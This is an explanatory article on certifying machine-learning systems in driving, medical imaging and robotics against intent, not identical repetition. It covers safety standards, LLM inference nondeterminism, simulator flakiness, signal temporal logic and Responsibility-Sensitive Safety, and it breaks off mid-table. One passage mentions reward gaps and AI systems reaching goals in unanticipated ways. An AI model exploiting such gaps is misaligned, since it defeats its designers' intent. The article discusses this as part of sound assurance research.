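# Verifying AI systems against intent rather than repeated behaviour in driving, medical imaging and robotics

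## What does it mean to check a system against its intent?

Certification is the process by which an authority or independent assessor accepts that a product is safe enough for a stated use. For software in aircraft, cars and medical devices, much of the evidence has traditionally come from tests in which engineers give the software a known input and compare its output with an answer they wrote in advance. These tests are poorly suited to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from data, because the situations such programs meet never recur exactly and several different responses may be equally good. An alternative is verification against intent, in which the assessor asks whether a response serves the purpose people set for the system, whatever form the response takes.

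In an invented example, a driverless car is travelling at 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, past a van parked at the kerb when a pedestrian steps out from behind the van, 20 metres ahead. The car takes 0.3 seconds to detect the pedestrian and apply the brakes, and covers 3 metres in that time. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a then takes a further distance of v²/2a. Hard braking at 8 m/s² takes 6.25 metres, so the car stops almost 11 metres short of the pedestrian. Moderate braking at 4 m/s² takes 12.5 metres and leaves a gap of 4.5 metres. The car could also slow to 10 km/h and steer around the pedestrian, provided the opposite lane is empty.

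A driving examiner might accept any of these responses. Hard braking can endanger a cyclist close behind, moderate braking leaves less margin on a wet road, and steering out requires a clear view past the van. There is no single correct combination of braking and steering, so a test that only accepted braking at 4 m/s² in a straight line would fail cars that had done nothing wrong.

### Intent, specification and behaviour

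Intent is what the people responsible for a system want it to achieve and avoid. On the street with the van, they want nobody to come to harm and the passenger to arrive without needless stops. A specification states in writing what the system must and must not do, precisely enough to check. Behaviour is what the car does, on the road or in a test.

Aviation has a careful version of this division. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains three properties that grew out of a workshop sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration. The "desired behavior" is the set of needs and constraints that stakeholders express, including those that regulations and the safety assessment add. The record of these, typically a set of requirements, is the "defined intended behavior". A product merits approval if the record captures the desired behaviour correctly and completely,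 if the product is correct with respect to the record under foreseeable operating conditions, and if nothing extra in the product compromises safety. Holloway acknowledges that the scheme assumes these properties are sufficient, which nobody has yet demonstrated conclusively.

The van example shows how intent, specification and behaviour can differ. Suppose the specification is "the car shall stop at least 2 metres short of any pedestrian detected in its lane". A car that steers slowly around the pedestrian breaks this rule but harms nobody. If a child stands half hidden at the corner of the van, one step outside the lane, a car can hold 36 km/h without breaking the rule, even though the rule is meant to prevent that danger. A car may also stop in the right place only because its software classified the van's shadow as an obstacle. It would then have a perfect test record but might not stop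 for a pedestrian on a cloudy day, when the shadow is missing.

The child at the corner matters most for certification, since a check against the specification alone would pass the car. Holloway notes the conventional wisdom that many errors are really errors in the requirements, where a product meets a specification that is wrong. He adds that the aviation industry still counts this as a failure. Car makers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for a closely related problem. According to *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), it addresses unreasonable risk that stems from functional insufficiencies or from reasonably foreseeable misuse. A functional insufficiency is a hazard that arises when every part works as designed but the design cannot handle the situation.

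*Safe AI* (2022) uses the term "semantic gap" for the discrepancy between intended and specified functionality, and traces it to three causes. The surroundings are complex and unpredictable, so is the system itself, and the system takes over decisions that once rested on human intuition or ethical judgement, which nobody can fully specify. A human driver would slow down near the half-hidden child without any written rule. Designers of a driverless car cannot leave that part of the task to a driver, as designers of ordinary car software could. Holloway's scheme therefore depends heavily on one of its assumptions, that stakeholders have the knowledge to express the desired behaviour. An applicant need only state this assumption, without justifying it. Stakeholders can certainly express the purpose for the street with the van, but it is much less clear that they can express everything that follows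 from it.

### Terms used in testing

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that a system which meets them does what people need in real use. On the street with the van, verification would measure the 2-metre gap, while validation should reveal the child at the corner. Usage varies between industries, so Holloway and his colleagues kept both words out of their definitions. They feared that readers would skip the explanations and assume the meanings they already knew.

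A test oracle is the means of deciding whether a test's output is acceptable. The simplest oracle is a stored expected value, but that is the wrong choice for the car behind the van. An oracle can also be a second program, a general property that every acceptable output must have, or a human expert.

A system is deterministic if it gives the same output whenever its complete input and internal state are the same. Repeatability is how closely results agree when engineers run a test again under the same conditions. Even with deterministic software, two runs past the same van can end differently if the sun has moved and changed the camera image. A deterministic system can also be hard to predict. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning defines predictability as the degree to which somebody can correctly forecast a system's state, and names excessive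 complexity as one thing that limits it.

The operational design domain is the set of stated conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather or patient groups. EASA's definition also includes the range of each condition and how the conditions depend on each other. For example, a car's permitted top speed could fall as rain gets heavier. Within the domain, engineers test with scenarios, which are descriptions of events whose details can vary. In one scenario, a pedestrian emerges from behind a parked vehicle, and engineers can vary the car's speed, the distance and the light.

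### How engineers certify conventional safety software

The conventional method starts with hazards. For ordinary brake software, engineers identify the hazard that the driver presses the pedal and the car does not slow. They derive a requirement from it, say that brake pressure must reach a set level within 150 milliseconds of the pedal signal (again, an invented number). Designers break this into smaller requirements for the sensor, the processor and the valve, and programmers write code for each. A record links every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. A tester then supplies a pedal signal, measures the pressure and compares it with the expected value. If the two don't match, a programmer follows the links back to the faulty code and fixes it.

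Developers can also follow the links from code back to requirements to find code that implements none of them. Under DO-178C, the main standard for airborne software, the effort required grows with the consequences of failure, from level E, where a failure has no effect on safety, to level A, where it could be catastrophic. At level A, developers must show, among other things, that their tests exercised every decision in the code and that each condition within a decision can change its outcome.

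ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, takes a similar approach. According to Daw and Holloway's *From Skepticism to Understanding*, manufacturers define safety goals and functional safety requirements for normal and faulty conditions, then verify the product in stages, from single software units to the integrated system. Engineers draw the process as a V, with increasingly detailed requirements down the left side and tests up the right. According to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), the left side depends on the premise that each component's safety requirements are completely specified and that engineers can verify every refinement against the level above. Aerospace standards share that premise.

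Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, adds a second premise, that conventional assurance treats software failures as systematic. On this view, a failure comes from a design fault that people can find by review, analysis and testing, and removing the fault eliminates the failure.

Aviation software has a good safety record, but Graydon and Holloway caution in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that people often infer fitness for use from conformity with a standard, while little is known about whether such standards work. Conformity also does not by itself cover the step from software to system. In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) observes that software verification aims at correctness, whereas assurance of a whole system aims at probabilistic properties such as reliability. He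 connects the two through the probability that a piece of software is perfect. Perfection is at least conceivable for a short, fully specified brake routine.

### Learned components

A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training data. Its core is a model, which EASA defines as a parameterised function that maps inputs to outputs. It can be written as y = f(x; θ), where x might be a camera image, y a list of detected objects, and θ the parameters, or weights. A modern neural network often has millions of weights or more. In supervised learning, developers collect N examples, each an image xᵢ with a correct label yᵢ. A training algorithm then adjusts θ to make the average error, (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ), as small as it can, where L measures how far an output is from its label. Developers usually freeze the weights before deployment. Adelard considers a component that keeps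 learning in use probably infeasible to assure in most cases, because the assessor would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

Programmers can check the code that runs a trained model in the ordinary way, for instance by proving that it never crashes. But that code only multiplies and adds. No line of it corresponds to the requirement "detect pedestrians", because whatever ability the model has to detect them is spread across its weights. Engineers therefore can't trace the requirement to specific code and test that code against it, so they are largely limited to running the model on test inputs and checking its outputs.

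Even a better-organised project might not be able to supply the missing requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* cites evidence that people can define human categories such as "pedestrian" only partly by rules and need examples as well, a difficulty that led engineers to use machine learning. Adelard argues that if somebody could state the expected behaviour for every possible input, they could probably build the function without AI. In practice the stated requirement stays general ("identify humans within an image"), and the training data become the real specification. This specification is weak because it covers only the examples in the training set, whereas a proper one covers every input of a given kind, possibly infinitely many. As a result, according to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), what the model learns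 may not match the designers' objectives.

Machine-learned systems are also harder to repair than conventional software. A programmer who corrects one line of brake software can usually tell which other functions the change affects. Retraining a model on extra pictures of half-hidden children changes weights that the model also uses for every other image, so it may introduce new errors elsewhere. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) put the likelihood of misclassification on common tasks at between one in ten and one in a thousand, even after developers had applied many of the usual precautions. The figure is four years old and varies with the task, but Rushby's argument from correctness to reliability requires a real chance that the system has no faults at all, which such a classifier does not offer.

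Some of the older approach survives. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* reports an assessment by Salay and colleagues in which about 40 per cent of automotive software safety methods did not apply to machine learning models, so the other 60 per cent or so might. Most parts of a driverless car, including the brakes, are still conventional. EASA therefore keeps requirements-based assurance for the system as a whole and proposes "learning assurance" for the trained parts, which checks whether the data are correct and representative and whether the model performs well on inputs outside its training set. EASA still held this position in September 2026, when it told a conference of aviation authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process" behind it (EASA, 2026).

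### A driving system, a scan reader and a robot policy

The distance between purpose and written requirement takes a different form in each of the three fields.

For the driving system, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) shows how engineers turn "identify a pedestrian" into something they can measure. The detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around each pedestrian, and no box may be more than 10 per cent larger in any dimension than the smallest one that contains the whole pedestrian. If a pedestrian fills 50 by 150 pixels, the box may be at most 55 by 165. This requirement is useful because an oversized box misplaces the pedestrian. But a detector that never draws a box would also satisfy it, so engineers need companion requirements about missed pedestrians, and they need to scrutinise each of those in the same way.

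The scan reader is a model that examines medical images, such as X-rays in cancer screening, and flags those that may show disease. The AMLAS guidance suggests expressing its requirements as rates. The true positive rate is the share of diseased patients the reader flags, and the false positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags. If 10 of 1,000 patients have cancer and the required rates are 90 and 5 per cent, a reader that just meets them finds nine cancers, misses one, and sends about 50 healthy people for further tests. The rates are the same whether the missed cancer is a faint, slow-growing tumour or a large, obvious one, but doctors and patients would distinguish between the two, and that difference is part of the intent.

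A robot policy is a learned function that turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands many times a second. If its task is to put a mug on a shelf in a hospital kitchen, the arm may grasp the handle or the rim and approach from either side, as long as the mug arrives intact and nobody gets hurt. Mobile robots must also deal with open surroundings. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* gives the example of work yards with bicyclists and many other moving objects, where a safety function can act exactly as specified and still be unsafe in a case nobody foresaw.

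Developers often train robot policies by reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm tries out actions and adjusts the weights according to a numerical reward. The reward is another written substitute for intent, and it has its own gaps. For example, a reward for putting a mug on the shelf does not account for the person standing next to it. Regulatory guidance on reinforcement learning has come later than guidance on labelled data. EASA left reinforcement learning out of its 2024 paper and addressed it only in a proposed new issue, which it released for comment in June 2026. Assessors can find a success that looks odd as difficult to deal with as a failure. Adelard notes that AI systems have often reached their goals in ways their developers did not anticipate, and that the first steps of a good plan may look just like a malfunction. A human supervisor, or a runtime monitor (a separate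 component that checks the system during operation and can trigger a safe response), might then halt an arm that was about to set the mug down safely.

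## Why is identical repetition not enough to certify these systems?

When a tester sends a pedal signal to brake software and measures the right pressure, the result is also evidence of how the software will behave on later journeys. The software will give the same pressure whenever it receives the same signal, and drivers will keep producing that signal. Repeating the test checks that nothing outside the tester's control influenced the result.

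Identical repetition can fail to certify a driverless car, a medical scan reader or a robot for four reasons. First, the same input can lead to different outputs. Second, the same real situation never occurs twice. Third, a system can repeat a wrong response perfectly. Fourth, several different responses can be right, in which case a difference between two runs does not indicate a fault.

Many deployed networks are deterministic once trained. A pedestrian detector with frozen weights normally returns the same output for the same image when run on the same hardware and software. It could still miss a child half hidden behind a van, and it would then miss that child in every rerun. Repetition would therefore be weak evidence of safety even if nobody had ever observed a random output.

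### Where variation comes from

Some randomness is deliberate. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for each candidate and then picking one at random according to those probabilities. Some robot policies choose motor commands in a similar way. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the choice favours likely tokens, and at temperature zero the program always picks the most likely one. Engineers can also make random choices repeatable by fixing the seed, the number a program uses to generate its random sequence.

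A language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero, where one would expect them to be identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, traces this to how computers do arithmetic. They keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The company's engineers added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all very close to the exact answer, zero.

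Thinking Machines attributes language models' different answers to the same prompt to batching. A server processes requests that arrive together as one batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip divides up its sums. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Every step is deterministic given the whole batch, but no single user knows or controls it. For language models, the company rejects the popular explanation that the many cores of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order, pointing out that a chip can repeat one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times and return exactly the same digits.

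In September 2025 the company put one prompt to a language model 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, according to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, a programmer's account of the work. When two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. The engineers then rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition. After that, all 1,000 answers matched, but the model ran more slowly.

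This experiment used a single prompt and counted different wordings rather than errors, but the mechanism could matter to a hospital that sends scans to a shared server. If the AI system reading the scans flags every score above 0.5, a change from 0.4999999 to 0.5000001 sends a patient for further tests. A car that processes its camera images on its own computer, always in batches of the same size, should not have this problem.

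Sensor data varies even when the software is deterministic. Two photographs of an empty street, taken a second apart, differ slightly in almost every pixel, and a patient never lies in exactly the same position for two scans.

Timing between programs also matters. In Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, separate modules locate the car, detect obstacles, predict their movements and plan a path. Each module runs at its own pace and sends messages to the others, and the planner works from the latest messages it has received. If a prediction arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner uses an older one.

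Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects tests in *DeFT*. They collected 6,158 simulated scenarios from eight test generators and reran each one nine times. On the first run, 658 scenarios ended in a collision. Each round of reruns reproduced between 564 and 598 of those collisions, but only 471, or 72 per cent, recurred in all nine, even though Apollo's planner is itself deterministic. In one scenario, the car drives around a stationary vehicle and then approaches another waiting at a red light. In 16 of 20 simulations it stopped well behind the waiting vehicle, but sometimes it drew up alongside, turned left from a lane meant for going straight on, and hit that vehicle.

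Small differences like these can grow because a driving system's output affects its next input. A slightly later steering command puts the car in a slightly different place, where the camera records a slightly different image. Suppose (with invented numbers) that each step enlarges a deviation by 5 per cent and the system takes 20 steps a second. After five seconds, a 1-millimetre deviation has grown by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 130, to 13 centimetres. Feedback can also shrink a deviation, as when a car steers back to the centre of its lane. Growth is most likely when the system has to choose between two actions, such as passing or waiting. A system that reads medical scans one at a time doesn't have this feedback.

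Finally, the software itself can change between tests. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, discusses assistants based on language models in products such as clinical research platforms. The model's supplier may release a new version, and the product team may rewrite the model's instructions or update the documents it draws on for answers. Any of these can alter the assistant's behaviour without a visible change to the product's own code, so repeating an earlier test may mean testing a different system.

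### Driving tests that give different results

Developers use simulators partly because they expect simulated tests to be exactly repeatable. *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin) checked this for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator. A learned driving system drove 220 standard scenarios ten times each, for a total of 2,200 runs. Each scenario was a route of about 150 metres with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian emerging from between parked cars. The simulator counted collisions, red-light violations and other infractions.

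The counts differed between runs in 96 of the 220 scenarios (43.6 per cent), although neither the scenario nor the driving system had changed. Nearly half of these produced three or more different results. However, a car that ran one red light in some runs and two in others counted as inconsistent even though it failed every time, so the share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail could be lower.

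A step-by-step comparison of sensor data and driving commands from repeated runs showed that all 220 scenarios diverged at some point, 217 of them within the first three sets of sensor data. The driving system had hardly begun to act by then, which points to the way the simulator sets up a scene as the cause. Small early differences then seem to have grown. In one motorway scenario, another car sometimes accelerated and cut in front of the test car, causing a severe crash. In other runs it stayed further back and the two cars touched at a lower relative speed, after which the test car recovered and finished its route.

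Osikowicz and colleagues also report that the similarity between runs fell below 10 per cent after 12 simulated seconds. Small differences can produce a figure this low, because the measure multiplies together the similarity of every set of sensor data and every command, which makes 480 factors in 12 seconds. If each pair were 99.5 per cent alike, the product would be about 9 per cent. The figure shows that the runs were not identical, but it doesn't measure how far apart the cars were.

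In each of the other 124 scenarios, the ten runs also differed in detail but had the same infraction counts. An assessor who required identical runs would have rejected all 220 tests, even though most had consistent infraction counts.

The result does not apply to every simulator. In MetaDrive, a simpler program, only 3 of 1,000 scenarios gave inconsistent counts over ten runs. That test used a different driving system and different scenarios, so the two figures cannot be used to rank the simulators. The version of CARLA in the study also had a known fault in its collision detection, which may explain some of the variation in collisions. CARLA's developers claim that a later release is more repeatable.

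Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, examined five test set-ups across two simulators and found that inconsistent results were common and affected the outcome of testing. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a wheeled robot whose repeated runs differ because of the infrastructure that executes the tests, even without deliberate randomness in the robot's software. One suggested remedy is to run a test in several simulators and prioritise the cases where they agree, as *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) does with three lane-keeping systems and three simulators. Agreement makes it less likely that a result is an accident of one simulator, but simulators that share a simplification could agree on a wrong result.

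### The same street twice

If engineers removed all this variation, so that every simulated run past the parked van was identical, they would know exactly what the car does in that one simulated street. But on a real street, the light, the pedestrian's clothes and walking speed, the van's position and the wetness of the road would never all match the test.

Brake software tests cover few quantities, so engineers can step through the range of each, but a street has far too many for this. If a scenario had only ten details with ten possible values each (again, an invented example), there would be 10¹⁰ combinations, and simulating each for one minute would take about 19,000 years. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2020) concedes that no physical obstacle course could come close to replicating the endless variety of situations a driverless car must handle. Patients'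 bodies and the objects on a hospital kitchen counter also vary too much for tests to cover every case.

Passing the same test repeatedly is evidence about how a system behaves in that situation, but an assessor needs to know how it will behave in similar ones. Applying the result to those situations requires a further argument that small changes in the input won't cause large changes in the response. Assessors can't simply assume this for a learned component.

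### A repeatable collision

In a hypothetical test, two systems each drive a car towards the pedestrian behind the van 1,000 times. System A stops 0.5 metres too late every time. System B stops at a slightly different point in each run, between 1.8 and 3.1 metres short of the pedestrian.

B does what people want, even though its stopping points are spread over 1.3 metres. A is more repeatable, with no spread at all, but it hits the pedestrian in all 1,000 runs. A still needs another 0.5 metres to stop when it reaches the pedestrian, so with braking at 8 m/s² it hits them at √(2 × 8 × 0.5), or about 2.8 metres per second (10 km/h).

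A may fail because its software aims to stop 2 metres short but measures the distance from a roof sensor 2.5 metres behind the front bumper. The arithmetic is the same in each run, so the error is too. One run with a tape measure and a stated minimum gap would reveal it, and the other 999 would add nothing. B's spread could come from small delays in detection. At 10 metres per second, the car covers 1.3 metres in 0.13 seconds, so a camera that takes 20 pictures a second would produce this spread if B sometimes detected the pedestrian two or three pictures later.

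Let y₁, y₂, … be the responses in repeated runs, and let R be the set of acceptable responses. A repetition test requires y₁ = y₂ = …, whereas a test of intent requires every yᵢ to lie in R. System A satisfies the first condition and system B satisfies the second. Neither condition implies the other, except that when R contains only one response, satisfying the second condition also satisfies the first.

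That exception matters in medicine. A patient either has a tumour or does not, so if a scan reader flags a scan in the morning and clears the same scan in the afternoon, one of the two results is wrong. A rerun can therefore expose a fault even when nobody knows the true diagnosis. It cannot confirm that a reading is correct, because the scan reader may miss the same tumour both times. In driving and robotics R is usually larger, but people may still want to limit variation, because cyclists and pedestrians have to anticipate what a car will do, and a robot arm that takes a different route to the shelf each time is harder to work beside. The specification should then state that limit as a separate requirement.

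### What the rules require

The demand for repetition has legal force in the United States. Federal vehicle safety standards must be "objective". According to NHTSA, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has held that this means measurements "which are capable of repetition". The 1972 ruling came in a case Chrysler brought against the Department of Transportation.

As the agency words it, the measurement has to be repeatable, so two technicians who measure the same gap between bumper and pedestrian should get the same number. A standard could then require the car to stop at least 1 metre short in every run and leave the exact distance open, in which case system B would pass and system A would fail. Under a strict reading, the car would have to respond identically whenever the test conditions are identical, and B would struggle to pass.

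The looser reading is hard to apply in practice. NHTSA says the threshold in a standard clearly separates compliant products from noncompliant ones. If a car passes nine runs and fails the tenth, the agency needs a statistical rule for how many runs to make and how many failures to allow.

The agency's own history also shows that even a test as objective as stopping distance can miss dangers on the road. It once required trucks, tractor-trailers and buses with air brakes to stop without locking their wheels, and within distances far shorter than the large trucks of the time could achieve. Manufacturers had to fit more powerful brakes and antilock computers, which proved unreliable, and some trucks lost the use of their brakes entirely. Another appeals court struck the requirements down, finding them "neither reasonable nor practicable" when they took effect.

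Aviation certification starts from a traceable link between requirements and code. *CoDANN II*, a report by EASA and the company Daedalean on neural networks in aircraft, concludes that in machine learning this link is "statistical rather than deterministic" (quoted in Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). The developer of a trained network can't point to the line of code that meets a requirement, and can report only how often the network met it on a set of examples.

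Zietsman takes this to mean that a trained network breaks DO-178C's assumption that the same input produces the same output, but a frozen network can satisfy that assumption. If a detector finds 98 of 100 test pedestrians and misses the same two on every rerun, its outputs are deterministic. Their link to the requirement "detect pedestrians" is still statistical, because the design gives no way to predict which pedestrians the detector will miss next. Zietsman's argument is stronger for models that sample their outputs, where rerunning a test can't establish the behaviour even for a single input.

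### Should engineers force determinism?

Most of these sources of variation can arguably be removed. Teams can fix the seeds, keep the order of additions constant, make modules wait for one another and freeze the software version. Thinking Machines showed that this works for a language model. Nearly all the CARLA scenarios diverged at the start, so a better start-up procedure might fix much of the problem there.

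The effort is worthwhile, above all for finding faults. Huai and colleagues recorded the messages between Apollo's modules, worked out which ones the planner had used at each moment, and replayed them to the planner alone. This reproduced 224,888 of 231,463 planned paths exactly, whereas rerunning the full simulation reproduced about 1,100 on average. For all 658 collisions, the isolated planner computed the faulty path again in every rerun, and the method cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44 to 78 per cent. This helps programmers because a fault that appears in only four runs out of twenty is hard to fix. Accident investigators also need exact replay, because they have to establish what the software did with the data it had at the time.

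The planner produced the same faulty path every time, and each time it led into another vehicle. A separate check had revealed the fault by detecting a collision in the original simulation; repetition did not reveal it. Repetition also doesn't show whether a repair has worked. When the planner no longer produces the old path, the researchers take this as a sign that its code has changed to avoid the same collision. The new path still needs its own check, since it could lead into the opposite lane.

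Determinism can even hide a danger. If the engineers had forced the scenario with the waiting vehicle to run the same way every time, they would have tested only one of its possible courses. If the 20 simulations were representative, there was an 80 per cent chance that the car would stop safely in that one. The test would then have passed every time, even though the other timings would still occur in real traffic.

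A sensible compromise is to vary the conditions on purpose and record them. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend setting explicit seeds for any deliberate randomness, so that a tester can try many seeds and still replay any run exactly. As a first check for unwanted variation, they suggest running at least 30 scenarios ten times each, which takes at least 25 hours at five minutes a run.

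## How can intent be written so that a test can check it?

Running many varied tests is only useful if testers can decide which runs were acceptable. Engineers write down properties that a computer can check against the recording of any run, for example that the gap between car and pedestrian never fell below 2 metres, because nobody can list every acceptable response to a busy street. Turning what people want into such a property takes several steps, and each one loses some of the original meaning.

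### From an intention to a number

Almost everyone understands the intention "Do not endanger pedestrians". It rules out colliding with them, driving past so close that they have to jump back, and stopping across a pavement so that they must walk in the road.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how developers wrote requirements for SMIRK, a research system that brakes a simulated car when it is about to hit a pedestrian on a country road. The developers identified two hazards. SMIRK could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake for something that isn't one, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as more severe, although the driver can still brake in that case and can do nothing about ghost braking. Neither hazard covers a near miss, such as when a pedestrian has to jump back from the car.

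SMIRK's main requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The developers took "imminent" to mean less than 4 seconds away, assuming that the car and pedestrian both keep their present speed and direction. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 78 metres in that time. Under this definition, a collision with a child standing at the kerb and about to run out is not yet imminent.

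The developers then set limits that a test can measure. The camera component must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93 per cent accuracy, and may miss no more than 7 per cent of those within 50 metres. In 99 per cent of sequences of five consecutive images, it may miss each pedestrian in at most one image. The 93 per cent comes from a worked example in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. SMIRK's developers checked that their system could work with that figure, but this check does not show that 93 per cent is safe enough.

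An overall percentage can also hide a risk to one group of people. One of the eight human figures in SMIRK's image data is a child. If the test images were spread evenly across the eight, a detector that missed half the images of the child and none of the adults would miss 6.25 per cent overall, which is within the limit. This detector would probably fail the requirement on sequences, because all its misses would be in the child's sequences. The limits therefore have to be applied together, and an assessor has to look for the failures that each one allows.

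SMIRK's operational design domain narrows the meaning further, to clear daylight with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line. The requirements also apply only to upright pedestrians, so they leave out someone who has fallen in the road. Anyone who asked for a car that does not endanger pedestrians would have meant to include that person. The developers chose these ideal conditions so that they could complete a safety case, and they warn against ever using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

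Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, trace this kind of loss to the nature of intentions, which are implicit, ambiguous and more varied than any explicit specification. One example is AI Clinician, a system that advises doctors on fluids and blood-pressure drugs for intensive-care patients with sepsis. The intention is to cure the patient, but the system sorts patients into 750 states using 48 recorded variables and recommends whatever is likely to move the patient to a higher-scoring state. Patients lose fluid in ways that the electronic record cannot capture, so the system may recommend more fluid when any doctor at the bedside could tell that the patient already has too much.

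Training a network on examples does not close the gap, because developers must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intent, as Burton and colleagues point out. In practice, engineers narrow the gap by restricting what the system does, for instance to certain stretches of motorway in good weather with no overtaking, though this makes the system less useful. SMIRK's developers restricted their system in a similar way.

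Writing a test from an official text instead of an intention still requires these choices. Rule 125 of the UK Highway Code advises drivers to adapt their speed to the road, the traffic and the conditions. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns this into several speed thresholds and counts a violation when the car exceeds the lowest of them. The paper presents these thresholds as its own interpretation of the code, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

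### Signal temporal logic

After choosing a threshold, engineers need to state exactly when it applies. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for statements about measured quantities that change over time, such as speed or distance. The simplest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, as in d ≥ 2, where d is the distance to a pedestrian in metres. Engineers combine these statements using "and", "or" and "not", and time operators, including "always" (G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U). "Stay at least 2 metres away for the next ten seconds" becomes G[0,10](d ≥ 2).

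STL gives each recording a robustness score, which measures by how much it satisfies or violates a formula. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) explains that a positive score means the recording satisfies the formula and a negative score means it violates it. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) sets out the basic rules for calculating the score. The score of d ≥ 2 is d − 2. Two statements joined by "and" get the smaller of their scores, and two joined by "or" get the larger. "Not" reverses the sign. "Always" takes the lowest score over the whole period, and "eventually" takes the highest.

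Suppose, with invented figures, that a car records distances of 6.0, 3.5, 2.4 and 3.1 metres as it passes a pedestrian. Subtracting the required 2 metres from each gives 4.0, 1.5, 0.4 and 1.1. The car's score is the lowest of these, 0.4 metres, so it passes. A closest approach of 1.5 metres would have scored −0.5 and failed. If a software update lowers a car's typical score from 1.5 to 0.4, the car still passes every test, but engineers can see from the score that its margin has shrunk.

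The same formula can score runs that all differ. If the minimum gap is 1 metre, the hypothetical system B, which stopped 1.8 to 3.1 metres short of the pedestrian, would score 0.8 to 2.1 metres.

The score has weaknesses that matter for safety. Because "always" keeps only the worst moment, a car that comes within 2.4 metres of a pedestrian for an instant scores the same as one that stays that close for a minute. The score also leaves out whatever happens between measurements. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and records the distance twice a second moves 5 metres between readings, and could hit somebody in that interval. A simulator has every pedestrian's position, but a real car may calculate the distance d from the same detector that is under test. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the recording contains no distance that could violate the formula.

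A precise formula can also misstate the intent. If a car has stopped at a crossing and a pedestrian walks past 1 metre from its bumper, the car scores −1 although it has done what people want. Engineers could limit the formula to moving cars by requiring that, at all times, either the speed v is below 1 metre per second or d ≥ 2. The stationary car now scores the larger of 1 − 0 and 1 − 2, which is 1, and passes. However, this score compares metres per second with metres, so it is no longer a distance, and engineers have to decide how to scale the two quantities. The new formula would also pass a car that creeps into a pedestrian at less than 1 metre per second, so engineers would also need a rule against contact.

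### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The distance a driver needs from the car in front depends on speed, so a fixed gap of 2 metres makes no sense on a fast road. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that calculates this distance. They start from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. They aim for a car that never causes an accident, because no car can guarantee that it will never be in one. A car boxed in on a motorway, for example, cannot stop others from hitting it.

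For a car following another in the same lane, the worst case is that the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car is still accelerating and takes some time to respond. The minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2c)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The response time of the rear car is ρ, and a is the most it might accelerate during that time. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b, and the front car brakes at no more than c. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car.

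Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds and a = 2, b = 4 and c = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres before it brakes. It is then travelling at 21 metres per second, so it needs another 441/8, or about 55.1 metres, to stop. The front car stops in 400/16 = 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres, which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers in about two seconds.

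The four assumed values largely decide this result. The table changes one at a time and leaves the two speeds alone.

| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² or more, instead of 4 | 12.8 m |
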